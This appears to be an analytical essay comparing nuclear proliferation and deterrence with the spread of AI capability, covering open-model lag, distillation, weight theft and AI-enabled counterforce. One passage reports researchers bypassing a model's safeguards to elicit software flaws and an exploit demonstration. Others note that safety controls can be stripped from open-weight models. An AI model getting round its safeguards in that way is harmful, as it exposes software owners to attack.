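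They concluded that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a qualified sense. If design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, the tacit knowledge would disappear with them. The documents would survive, but a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent part of it.

The interviews are stronger evidence for this than the timelines. Britain spent much of those five years building reactors and a plant to make plutonium, so the delay does not show how much time its designers lost because they lacked skill. The Livermore experiment also suggests that good physicists can work out a simple design from books, but it did not test whether they could have machined the plutonium or made the explosives fire at precisely the right moment.

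AI developers have tacit knowledge too. An experienced engineer can tell from a small irregularity that a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is about to fail, and knows which shortcuts seem to work at small scale but fail at large scale. If everyone who had trained frontier models retired, their successors would have to relearn much of this. The existing models would still work, because running a model requires hardly any of the skill needed to build it. Uninvention in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense could therefore apply to building new models, but much less to the ones already in circulation.

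### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan came closer than anyone to selling nuclear know-how as a package. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company, and took home centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. After building up Pakistan's enrichment programme, he and his partners sold designs, components and advice to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also bought drawings for a bomb.

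The network's customers got less than this suggests. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium in a full chain of centrifuges until April 2006. It had suspended the work for part of that time under diplomatic pressure. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 with most of its equipment not yet in use. North Korea built a bomb, but its first test used plutonium from its own reactor. Robichaud thinks the international controls held up surprisingly well against the network. The record supports him on the spread of bombs, but the network clearly helped spread the ability to enrich uranium, which is harder to undo.

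### Why the forecasts of many nuclear states failed

The spread of nuclear know-how has not reliably led to the spread of weapons. There are far fewer nuclear states today than officials in the early 1960s expected. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell to a half or a fifth of its level at the time. Kennedy used this study the next month when he publicly warned of 15 or more nuclear states by the 1970s.

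An earlier forecast named eight countries that might build nuclear weapons. By the end of 1973, only China and Israel had done so. India exploded a device the following year, and South Africa later built six weapons, which it then dismantled. The other four never built any. The CIA also overestimated how far the weapons would spread when it listed ten more states with the means and the motive after India's test. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since then, and the world has nine nuclear states today.

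The forecasters were largely right about the spread of knowledge and technology. According to Robichaud, about two dozen non-nuclear states keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. But the forecasters assumed that a state able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, though he had only three examples at the time. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided against it. American and Soviet security guarantees made a bomb less useful, while export controls, sanctions and the threat of air strikes made pursuing one harder and riskier. In his view, a growing norm against having the bomb at all may have mattered more than any of these.

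So the nuclear case does not support the inference that weapons spread when knowledge does. A country that knew how to build a bomb still needed fissile material, and some countries chose not to build one. Comparable barriers do less to limit the spread of AI. Someone who only wants to run a copied model can skip training, the most expensive step, and a government that gave up advanced AI would lose something its hospitals and factories could use, which was not true of the bomb. Forecasts of AI's spread could still be wrong, because much of that spread depends on companies choosing to publish their models' weights, and they could stop.

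### How AI know-how moves

Publication is the most ordinary way for know-how to spread. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing the method, which any other laboratory could then try. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model.

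Staff who change employers take tacit knowledge with them. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, with pay packages reportedly as high as hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. It scored 155.1 on a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, almost level with Anthropic's best model of two months earlier. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta had released a year before, scored 130.6 when the leading models were around 147. The comparison overstates the new recruits' contribution, because Scout was a small model and Meta had also bought an enormous number of chips. Governments could keep bomb designers from leaving for a rival, but California, where most American laboratories are based, does not enforce contracts that stop engineers from joining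 a competitor.

Publishing a model's weights gives others the finished model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all did this with strong models in the first half of 2026. Users can remove the safety controls from such models and retrain them for particular tasks without relying on the developer, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out in a report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The developer also cannot enforce a safeguard after release, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

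In distillation, a developer sends a rival's stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can do this as a paying customer, without access to the rival's weights. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry told Axios that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was out by mid-June. That left Z.ai about eight weeks, enough time to train an existing model further on GPT-5.5's answers but hardly enough to build one from scratch.

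Of all the channels, theft of weights has the least public evidence. No leading developer has confirmed that a foreign government has stolen a frontier model, and a competent thief would copy the file unnoticed. The best-documented cases concern other secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to benefit China. Developers still take the risk to weights seriously. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Over a connection limited to ten megabits a second, copying the one-terabyte file discussed above would take more than nine days instead of two hours, which gives the company time to notice.

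### The order against foreign users of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to control who could use a finished model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

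Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, the government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

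The episode supports both sides of the argument about excludability. A government can withdraw a model overnight if the developer keeps the weights and sells access, which no one could do with a published bomb design. But the only tool available was very blunt. When Anthropic repeated the test on weaker models, every one found the same flaws and could reproduce the demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If Anthropic's finding is right, the order denied paying customers an ability that people elsewhere already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though. The case also concerned one minor technique, so it does not show that any foreign model matched Fable 5 overall.

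### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap on its index was eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model on each day and counted the days since the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

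Counting only significant differences in score shortens the measured lag. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the underlying test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If its central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from the previous August but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier with 153.5.

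Epoch's estimates suggest that good methods can save a lot of computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released in July 2025. By Epoch's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about one eighty-sixth as much computing power. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Moonshot benefited from whatever it learned from other companies' models, but the difference would still be large even if the estimates were off by several times.

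Other groups have measured lags in different ways. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only hacking skills, using what The Decoder describes as specific cyber tasks and simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 on software, science and other subjects. It had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, and the website Signal and Syntax summarised the result. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies a method like Epoch's to the index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

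| Source | What it tested | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | index of many benchmarks | best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | furniture assembly | open-weight models generally | about 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | cyber tasks only | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | overall capabilities | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
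| Signal and Syntax, on CAISI's results | several subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

How far open models lag depends on the test as well as the model, and it is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average was three months in the period up to October 2025 and has grown since, whereas AISI found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and a narrower one in 2026. All of these figures are far below the Soviet Union's four-year lag. Because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, the figures also show roughly how far China is behind the United States.

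Benchmark comparisons are only a rough guide, and most of what they leave out would make the real gap larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, which Epoch thinks may be because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Companies with closed models do not always release their best, and outsiders cannot test the models they hold back. A gap measured in months also doesn't show how far a model's score is behind the current leader's. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching a 3.4-month-old model, but Fable 5 already had 60. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run at once, or whether its engineers could have built the model without a leader to follow.

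### Whether secrecy will slow the spread

A sceptic could object that this is a passing phase. Developers used to publish their methods and now mostly keep them secret. Epoch's data reflects the change. Epoch lists the training compute of most recent closed models as unknown or speculative, but can estimate that of many Chinese open models with some confidence. If the methods stay secret, followers may fall further behind.

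The Manhattan Project had military guards, censored mail and isolated sites, but Soviet spies still infiltrated it. According to Hatz's summary, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that key ideas would leak from an AI project at a similar rate even with security like that of Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. Ord was arguing against postponing safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because a leader with rivals so close would have little time to do it.

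Ord's case is persuasive about the spread of ideas, because AI companies have much weaker security than Los Alamos had, hire from all over the world and lose staff to one another every month. It is less persuasive about how close rivals would be, because the Soviet Union had the ideas by 1945 but needed four more years to test a bomb. For AI, the equivalent delay would come from acquiring chips, and a follower that already had plenty would be delayed much less.

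DeepSeek's R1 is more direct evidence against the objection, since OpenAI's silence about how o1 worked gave it a lead of only about four months. Rivals could see from the product that the approach worked. Knowing that a bomb could work was likewise one of the advantages the Livermore physicists had over the designers of the first one. Distillation doesn't require a leak either, because it uses answers that the leading company sells to anyone. Restricting access to models may therefore matter more than keeping methods secret. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners. If a company used its best model entirely in-house, rivals would have nothing to distil and little to imitate. They would have to steal the weights, recruit the people who made the model, or work out the methods themselves.

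## What a lead is worth

Researchers put the best open AI models only a few months behind the best closed ones. That lag could be trivial or disastrous, depending on what the leader can do in the meantime. In the 1960s, American nuclear planners concluded that a state could be far behind in warheads and still be safe from attack, as long as it had a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. It also needed enough surviving warheads to reach what the planners called sufficiency, the point beyond which more weapons add little to deterrence.

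### How many warheads are enough

McNamara, who ran the Pentagon from 1961 to 1968, used "assured destruction" as his test for how many nuclear weapons to buy. It meant the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a Soviet surprise attack. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), by the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, quotes his first figures for this. In November 1962 he told President Kennedy that it seemed reasonable to require the ability to destroy 25 per cent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. The Pentagon later settled on 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of the industry.

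Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, published the office's calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry, according to the *Editorial Note* on the book by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Doubling the number to 200 would raise these shares only to 21 and 72 per cent.

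McNamara used a longer table of the same kind, which the Natural Resources Defense Council reprints. The table's assumptions differ from the book's, so its figures for 100 and 200 warheads are lower. The last column here divides the extra deaths at each step by the extra warheads.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra 100 warheads (millions) |
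|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 21 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 11 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 6.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 3.8 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 2.3 |

The damage curve flattens because the first warheads go to the largest cities. Cities can't move, so a planner has a fairly stable number of targets, as Leitenberg notes in a study of American weapons for attacking enemy nuclear forces. McNamara put the bend in the curve at 400 warheads and said that beyond about 850, the attacker would be hitting towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

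The 25 per cent standard was a judgement, and McNamara had no evidence that a lower level would fail to deter the Soviet leaders. The standard was also useful in budget fights. His adviser William Kaufmann called the doctrine primarily a device "to try to fend off the Air Force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. But the returns from additional warheads diminish whatever the standard. If the prospect of losing ten cities is enough to deter a government, far fewer than 400 warheads will do.

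Neither superpower stopped at 400 megatons. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara said that the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. Part of the excess was insurance, since his staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines to be able to deliver 400 megatons each. Commanders also wanted to hit military targets, where the returns from extra weapons diminish much later because an enemy can always build more silos.

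### Deterring from behind

McNamara's table counts only the warheads that reach their targets, which may be a small part of what a state owns. Suppose one state has 2,000 warheads at airfields and in silos that its enemy can locate, and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them. A second state has 400 and loses all except the 200 on submarines that its enemy can't find. If 80 per cent of the surviving weapons work, the first state can retaliate with 80 warheads and the second with 160. The forum post *AI and ISR* likewise argues that the number of warheads doesn't matter if an enemy can eliminate them all in its opening move.

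The Pentagon applied this reasoning to its own lead. In 1967 the United States had about 4,500 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,000. Yet McNamara's 1966 *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson estimated that Soviet retaliation would kill 28 per cent of Americans even if the United States struck first in 1971.

China is a harder test because its force was much smaller. It tested a bomb in 1964, and two years later McNamara was confident that China could not threaten American society before 1972. Only 15 of its nearly 300 nuclear-capable bombers could fly more than 600 miles. Its one missile submarine would have needed 40 to 45 days to get within range of the United States, long enough for the US Navy to sink it. China did not field a missile able to reach most of the United States until the early 1980s, and it then kept only about 20 for roughly two decades, while each superpower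 had thousands of warheads.

Nobody attacked China's nuclear forces in that time, although Soviet officials hinted that they might during the border fighting of 1969. One explanation is that other governments could never be sure of destroying every Chinese missile and did not want to risk losing a city. Another is that no government wanted a war with China badly enough to try. The record fits both explanations, so it is weaker evidence that small arsenals deter attack than it first appears.

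Small arsenals also give an enemy more hope of escaping retaliation. McNamara considered a light missile defence that would give fuller protection against a small Chinese attack, but rejected as infeasible any attempt to keep American deaths very low in a heavy Soviet one. The Federation of American Scientists said in a post-Cold War study that destroying an enemy's nuclear forces was essentially hopeless when Russia had thousands of weapons, but may be less so against much smaller arsenals. China's leaders seem to have decided that their old force was no longer sufficient. Since about 2020 China has dug hundreds of new silos, and the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts its stockpile at roughly 600 warheads.

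### The American monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was the largest lead anyone ever held in the nuclear race, but the United States could not use it to dictate terms. When Secretary of State James Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, he hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next four years the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Truman answered the blockade with an airlift. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

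The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked from outside. A 1948 American war plan called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, but the stockpile held only about 50. American officials also believed that the Soviet army could respond by overrunning much of Western Europe. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Enthoven recalled that belief in overwhelming Soviet superiority on land still shaped American strategy in the 1950s, though some experts doubted it. Truman also did not want to use the bomb again.

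The lead still had some value. It probably reassured West European governments, and the Soviet Union did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. But a threat to destroy cities was too extreme to be believable in a dispute over a road or an election. One reason for caution in applying this case to AI is that a country with a lead in AI could use it in less extreme ways, such as breaking into a rival's computer networks or outselling its companies.

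### Having a weapon and having a better one

In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn describe the strategic value of acquiring nuclear weapons as binary. A state either has them or doesn't, and even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat it. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment sites as a sign of how much governments care about whether a state gets its first bomb. They describe the value of AI as continuous. It rises with performance, as it does for aircraft carriers and engines, and a country is not feared just for having a chatbot or a machine gun.

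The contrast is useful but oversimplifies the nuclear side. China had the bomb in 1966, but McNamara still did not regard China as a threat to American society. It lacked a way to deliver the bomb to the United States and keep enough weapons safe from attack. The value of a nuclear arsenal therefore rises steeply with the first few deliverable weapons, continues to rise as a state makes its force harder to destroy, and then levels off. It is much less clear whether the value of more capable AI levels off at all.

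### Whether AI has a sufficiency point

Nobody has drawn a curve like McNamara's for AI, and a single curve would probably be misleading because AI has many uses. In some of them, how capable a system needs to be depends on how capable the rival's system is.

In cyber defence, having a model almost as good as the attacker's may not help much. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws. The defender's model finds 950, which the owner repairs, and the attacker's newer model finds 980. The attacker has at least 30 flaws left and may need only one or two. In nuclear deterrence the defender has the easier task, because it needs only a few warheads to survive, while the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them.

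Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by searching their own source code before releasing it, keeping important systems off the internet, and buying access to the leader's model if the leader will sell it. A program that nobody changes could eventually have no flaws left. But programmers keep writing new code, so a cyber defender never has the fixed set of targets that made McNamara's curve flatten.

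In intelligence work, the value of a better model depends on the task. Once a model transcribes and translates intercepted calls as accurately as a good linguist, a better one adds little, and the agency's main limit is how many calls it can intercept. A better model can remain useful for telling real missile launchers from decoys, because the other side can improve the decoys.

Economic output has no obvious ceiling, but a country that is behind does not lose what it already has. A factory with year-old software can still make its goods, although it may lose customers to a competitor with better software. The danger builds slowly, because a country that grows faster for 20 years can eventually afford far more weapons. A country's computing capacity may matter as much as the quality of its best model. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* reports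 the laboratory's estimate that a network of AI agents could try tens of thousands of variations on an algorithm for a few hundred dollars. The researchers expect countries that can run large AI systems to have the advantage in innovation.

Horowitz and Kahn come closest to proposing a sufficiency point for AI. They suggest that open models slightly behind the leaders may be good enough for most business uses and for core military functions, including autonomous systems, intelligence, maintenance and logistics. This is plausible for maintenance tasks such as predicting when an engine needs repair, but less convincing for autonomous drones, which have to beat the enemy's.

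### Being first or adopting widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that being first with a general-purpose technology matters less than spreading it through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he tests this on past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, helped by its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, and became the leading economic power. Japan did very well in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, which spread computing more widely.

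If Ding is right about AI, a country a few months behind at the frontier can pull ahead economically by training more engineers and getting more firms to use the models it has. The gains will take years or decades to appear, and no single model release will suddenly shift power. The share of factories and hospitals that use AI well, and the productivity they gain from it, would be better signs of who is winning. China's policy of spreading AI through its industries fits this view better than a race to build the first AGI does.

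People who expect superintelligence predict something much more abrupt. Like Aschenbrenner, they think the first country to build self-improving AI could stay ahead for good. Its systems might disable an enemy's military communications or produce weapons the enemy can't counter. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, quotes a report that compares such a country's power to that of "the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The comparison doesn't show what technology does by itself, because tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Spanish. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence ambiguous and unproven, but they concede that it could give AI the binary value they otherwise deny it has.

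On this second view, a lead might look almost worthless until the threshold, when followers would stop catching up. Ding would expect lags of a few months, but they don't count against superintelligence, because its proponents also expect small lags until AI takes over much of AI research. A leader whose progress sped up while its followers fell steadily further behind would be more telling evidence. Even then, Ding's argument would apply to whatever the new system could not do by itself. For example, even a brilliant design for a missile interceptor would still need factories, tests and launch sites.

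### Whether an AI lead could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons may also limit what a lead in AI is worth. Sam Winter-Levy, speaking with his colleague Nikita Lalwani on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, argued that a state leading in AI would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, so it could not simply impose its will on another nuclear power. But if AI made retaliation impossible, he said, the leader could threaten and dominate its rivals as no state has before. The episode is titled *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*.

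Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he says he thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike realistic by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher within minutes, hit the silos, prevent the victim from launching its missiles on warning, and shoot down any that survive. It would also have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that none of this is physically impossible, and that the expense has protected deterrence so far.

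He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side has to spend to offset each dollar the other spends. McNamara made such a calculation in 1966. A very extensive Soviet missile defence would have cost about $25 billion over five years. The United States could have kept assured destruction at an adequate level by spending about $3.4 billion on new submarine missiles and devices to help its warheads get through. The Soviet Union would have spent more than seven dollars for every American dollar and still have been vulnerable.

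Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the ratio by doing most of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. The leader could then afford several huge projects at once:

- Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites would look for submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the ones they found.
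- Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop missiles that survived the first strike.
- Very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo.

His numbers do not quite support the conclusion. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. His claim that the cost advantage would reverse assumes a $100,000 interceptor, which requires a hundredfold cut. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, mentions cuts by "orders of magnitude", but the evidence for even a tenfold cut is thin.

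Pimpale cites the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest goes on materials, components and production. Pimpale expects savings there too, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 while its parts cost a few thousand. He also thinks defence products have more paperwork to cut. But to reduce total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs by about 70 to 80 per cent.

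Rehman objects that AI will help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and hackers could insert false images into a satellite feed. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment on cameras, radar and heat sensors. He expects the advantage to swing back and forth, as it has throughout the nuclear age, and thinks any decisive lead may be brief. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that an attacker that knows only roughly where a submarine is might have to use many of its warheads on large areas of ocean to be sure of destroying it. This would be a particular problem for a country with as few warheads as China has.

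Much of this disagreement depends on how far behind the weaker side is. In describing the contest between hiding and searching, Rehman assumes that both sides have capable AI. Pimpale assumes that only one side's costs fall. He argues that the weaker state could not solve its problem by building more silos, submarines and launchers, because each would cost it more than the leader would spend to defeat it. But satellites and interceptors in these numbers would take years to build and launch, and other governments would see them going up. A lead of a few months would therefore be too short. Pimpale's scenario requires a lead that lasts for years, or one that grows, as people who expect superintelligence predict.

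The standard of success is also very high. Suppose a strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads, and missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the remaining 30. Three would get through. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) calculated that one 100-kiloton warhead could destroy about 50 square kilometres, where about 100,000 people live in a typical large city. Three warheads of that size would destroy areas where about 300,000 people live. That is far below McNamara's standard, but few American presidents would accept it, and none could rehearse the whole attack to find out whether three warheads would get through or thirty.

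### Knowing when a threshold has passed

A lead can frighten a rival only if the rival knows about it. Rehman points out that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more intelligence. He doubts that superintelligence will leave a similar trace. Governments may not be able to tell when a rival's AI has begun to improve itself, and even the country that built it might take time to recognise what it had. DeepSeek's success surprised outsiders, which showed how poorly they could judge a competitor even when its products were public.

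This would make an AI lead harder to use. A government that revealed its best system to intimidate a rival would also show the rival what to copy or guard against. If it kept the system secret, the rival would have no reason to give way. But uncertainty can make governments react to a lead that doesn't exist. In the late 1970s, many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which new Soviet missiles, each carrying several warheads, could destroy American missiles in their silos. The United States responded with a massive military build-up. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the window never existed.

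Rehman thinks that uncertainty about AI could likewise push governments into arms races and more aggressive spying. He thinks it might also discourage a first strike, because a leader who can't tell whether one would work has less reason to try it.

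## Whether falling behind in AI is more dangerous

The claim that falling behind in AI is the greater danger rests on three premises. The record mostly supports the first, that holders of fissile material could keep it from others. The second is that AI know-how spreads more easily. The record supports this for published methods and finished models, but much less for the ability to build a new frontier model. Even if both premises are true, the claim could still be false, because easy spread helps whoever is behind. The claim therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover.

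The comparison also depends on which country was behind in nuclear weapons. Thiessen imagines the Soviet Union pulling ahead in missiles when both superpowers already had plenty. Japan in August 1945 had no bomb, no ally with one and no way to retaliate, and atomic bombs destroyed two of its cities in three days. Falling behind in AI could be worse than that only if it let the leader do something comparable. People who say that falling behind in AI is more dangerous usually compare the worst imaginable AI outcome with a fairly safe kind of nuclear inferiority.

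### More rivals, scarce chips and short windows

The argument could still hold if AI's easy spread multiplies the threats. A country that is behind would then have to worry about many states, companies and criminal groups, not just one leader. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the main danger comes from this spread. He expects advanced AI to help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run campaigns that turn a society against itself.

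This revised argument does depend on AI spreading easily, but it no longer supports a claim about falling behind. A terrorist with a copied model threatens the leading country as much as the others. A two-year American lead over China would not stop anyone from misusing a model that is already public. The lead would help only if the better model improved the country's defences, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers did.

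Another way to repair the argument is to say that know-how spreads but the chips needed to use it do not. The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China, and better methods can offset only part of such a gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly new methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability, including one of threefold a year and another of tenfold. At the threefold rate, a country whose methods are four months old needs about 44 per cent more computing power to get the same result. A country with a fifth of its rival's chips would need methods about 18 months ahead of its rival's to make up the difference at that rate, or about eight months ahead at the tenfold rate.

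On these figures, the shortage of chips is a bigger handicap than the lag in methods. The repair therefore works as long as chips stay scarce. But it relies on a physical input that some countries can keep from others, and needing such an input was supposed to set nuclear weapons apart from AI.

A country might also suffer serious harm before it can catch up. If the leader can cripple its rival's networks in a month, the rival gains little from matching the leader's model three months later. This argument depends on how fast AI can do damage and whether the victim can hit back. The easier AI is to acquire, the weaker the argument is, because the leader has less time to act before its rival catches up.

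The argument is much less persuasive for countries with nuclear weapons, because they could retaliate. Fearon doubts that even an enormous AI advantage would make it safe to invade one. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network, and the attacker could not rehearse realistically. A short window is more dangerous for countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Such a window also matters for theft and sabotage too minor to provoke a nuclear response.

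### What a lag of some months amounts to

The remaining way to repair the argument is to claim that leads in AI compound, so that a small gap would grow into a large one. To see what this would require, it helps to convert a lag in time into a gap in capability. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

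Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months. A model four months behind then has half the leader's horizon, and one twelve months behind has an eighth. In general, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time).

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
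| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2 |

A year's lag could mean a factor of 16 or a factor of 2, depending on how fast the field is moving. With a doubling time of four months, a four-year lag like the Soviet Union's would mean a factor of 4,096. Counting months is therefore a poor way to compare the two races, and a few months in AI may matter more than a few months did in the 1940s.

However, being able to do tasks twice as long matters a great deal for some purposes and hardly at all for others. If the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks and the follower's can do 8-hour ones, both can do everything that takes a person an afternoon, and the follower's engineers can break many longer jobs into pieces. But if getting into a well-defended network takes 12 hours of unbroken work, the leader's model will often succeed where the follower's fails.

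The size of the factor also depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, but for mathematical convenience they treat each extra point as multiplying capability by about 2.7. On that scale, the average eight-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 is a factor of nearly 3,000, though the closed models were clearly not 3,000 times as useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that their main result does not depend on this choice of scale.

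None of these gaps grows if both countries progress at the same rate. A lead compounds only if being ahead makes further progress faster. Suppose a new model speeds up the leader's research so much that the leader's time horizon starts doubling every two months, while the follower's still doubles every four. If the leader's time horizon was initially twice as long as the follower's, it would be 16 times as long after a year.

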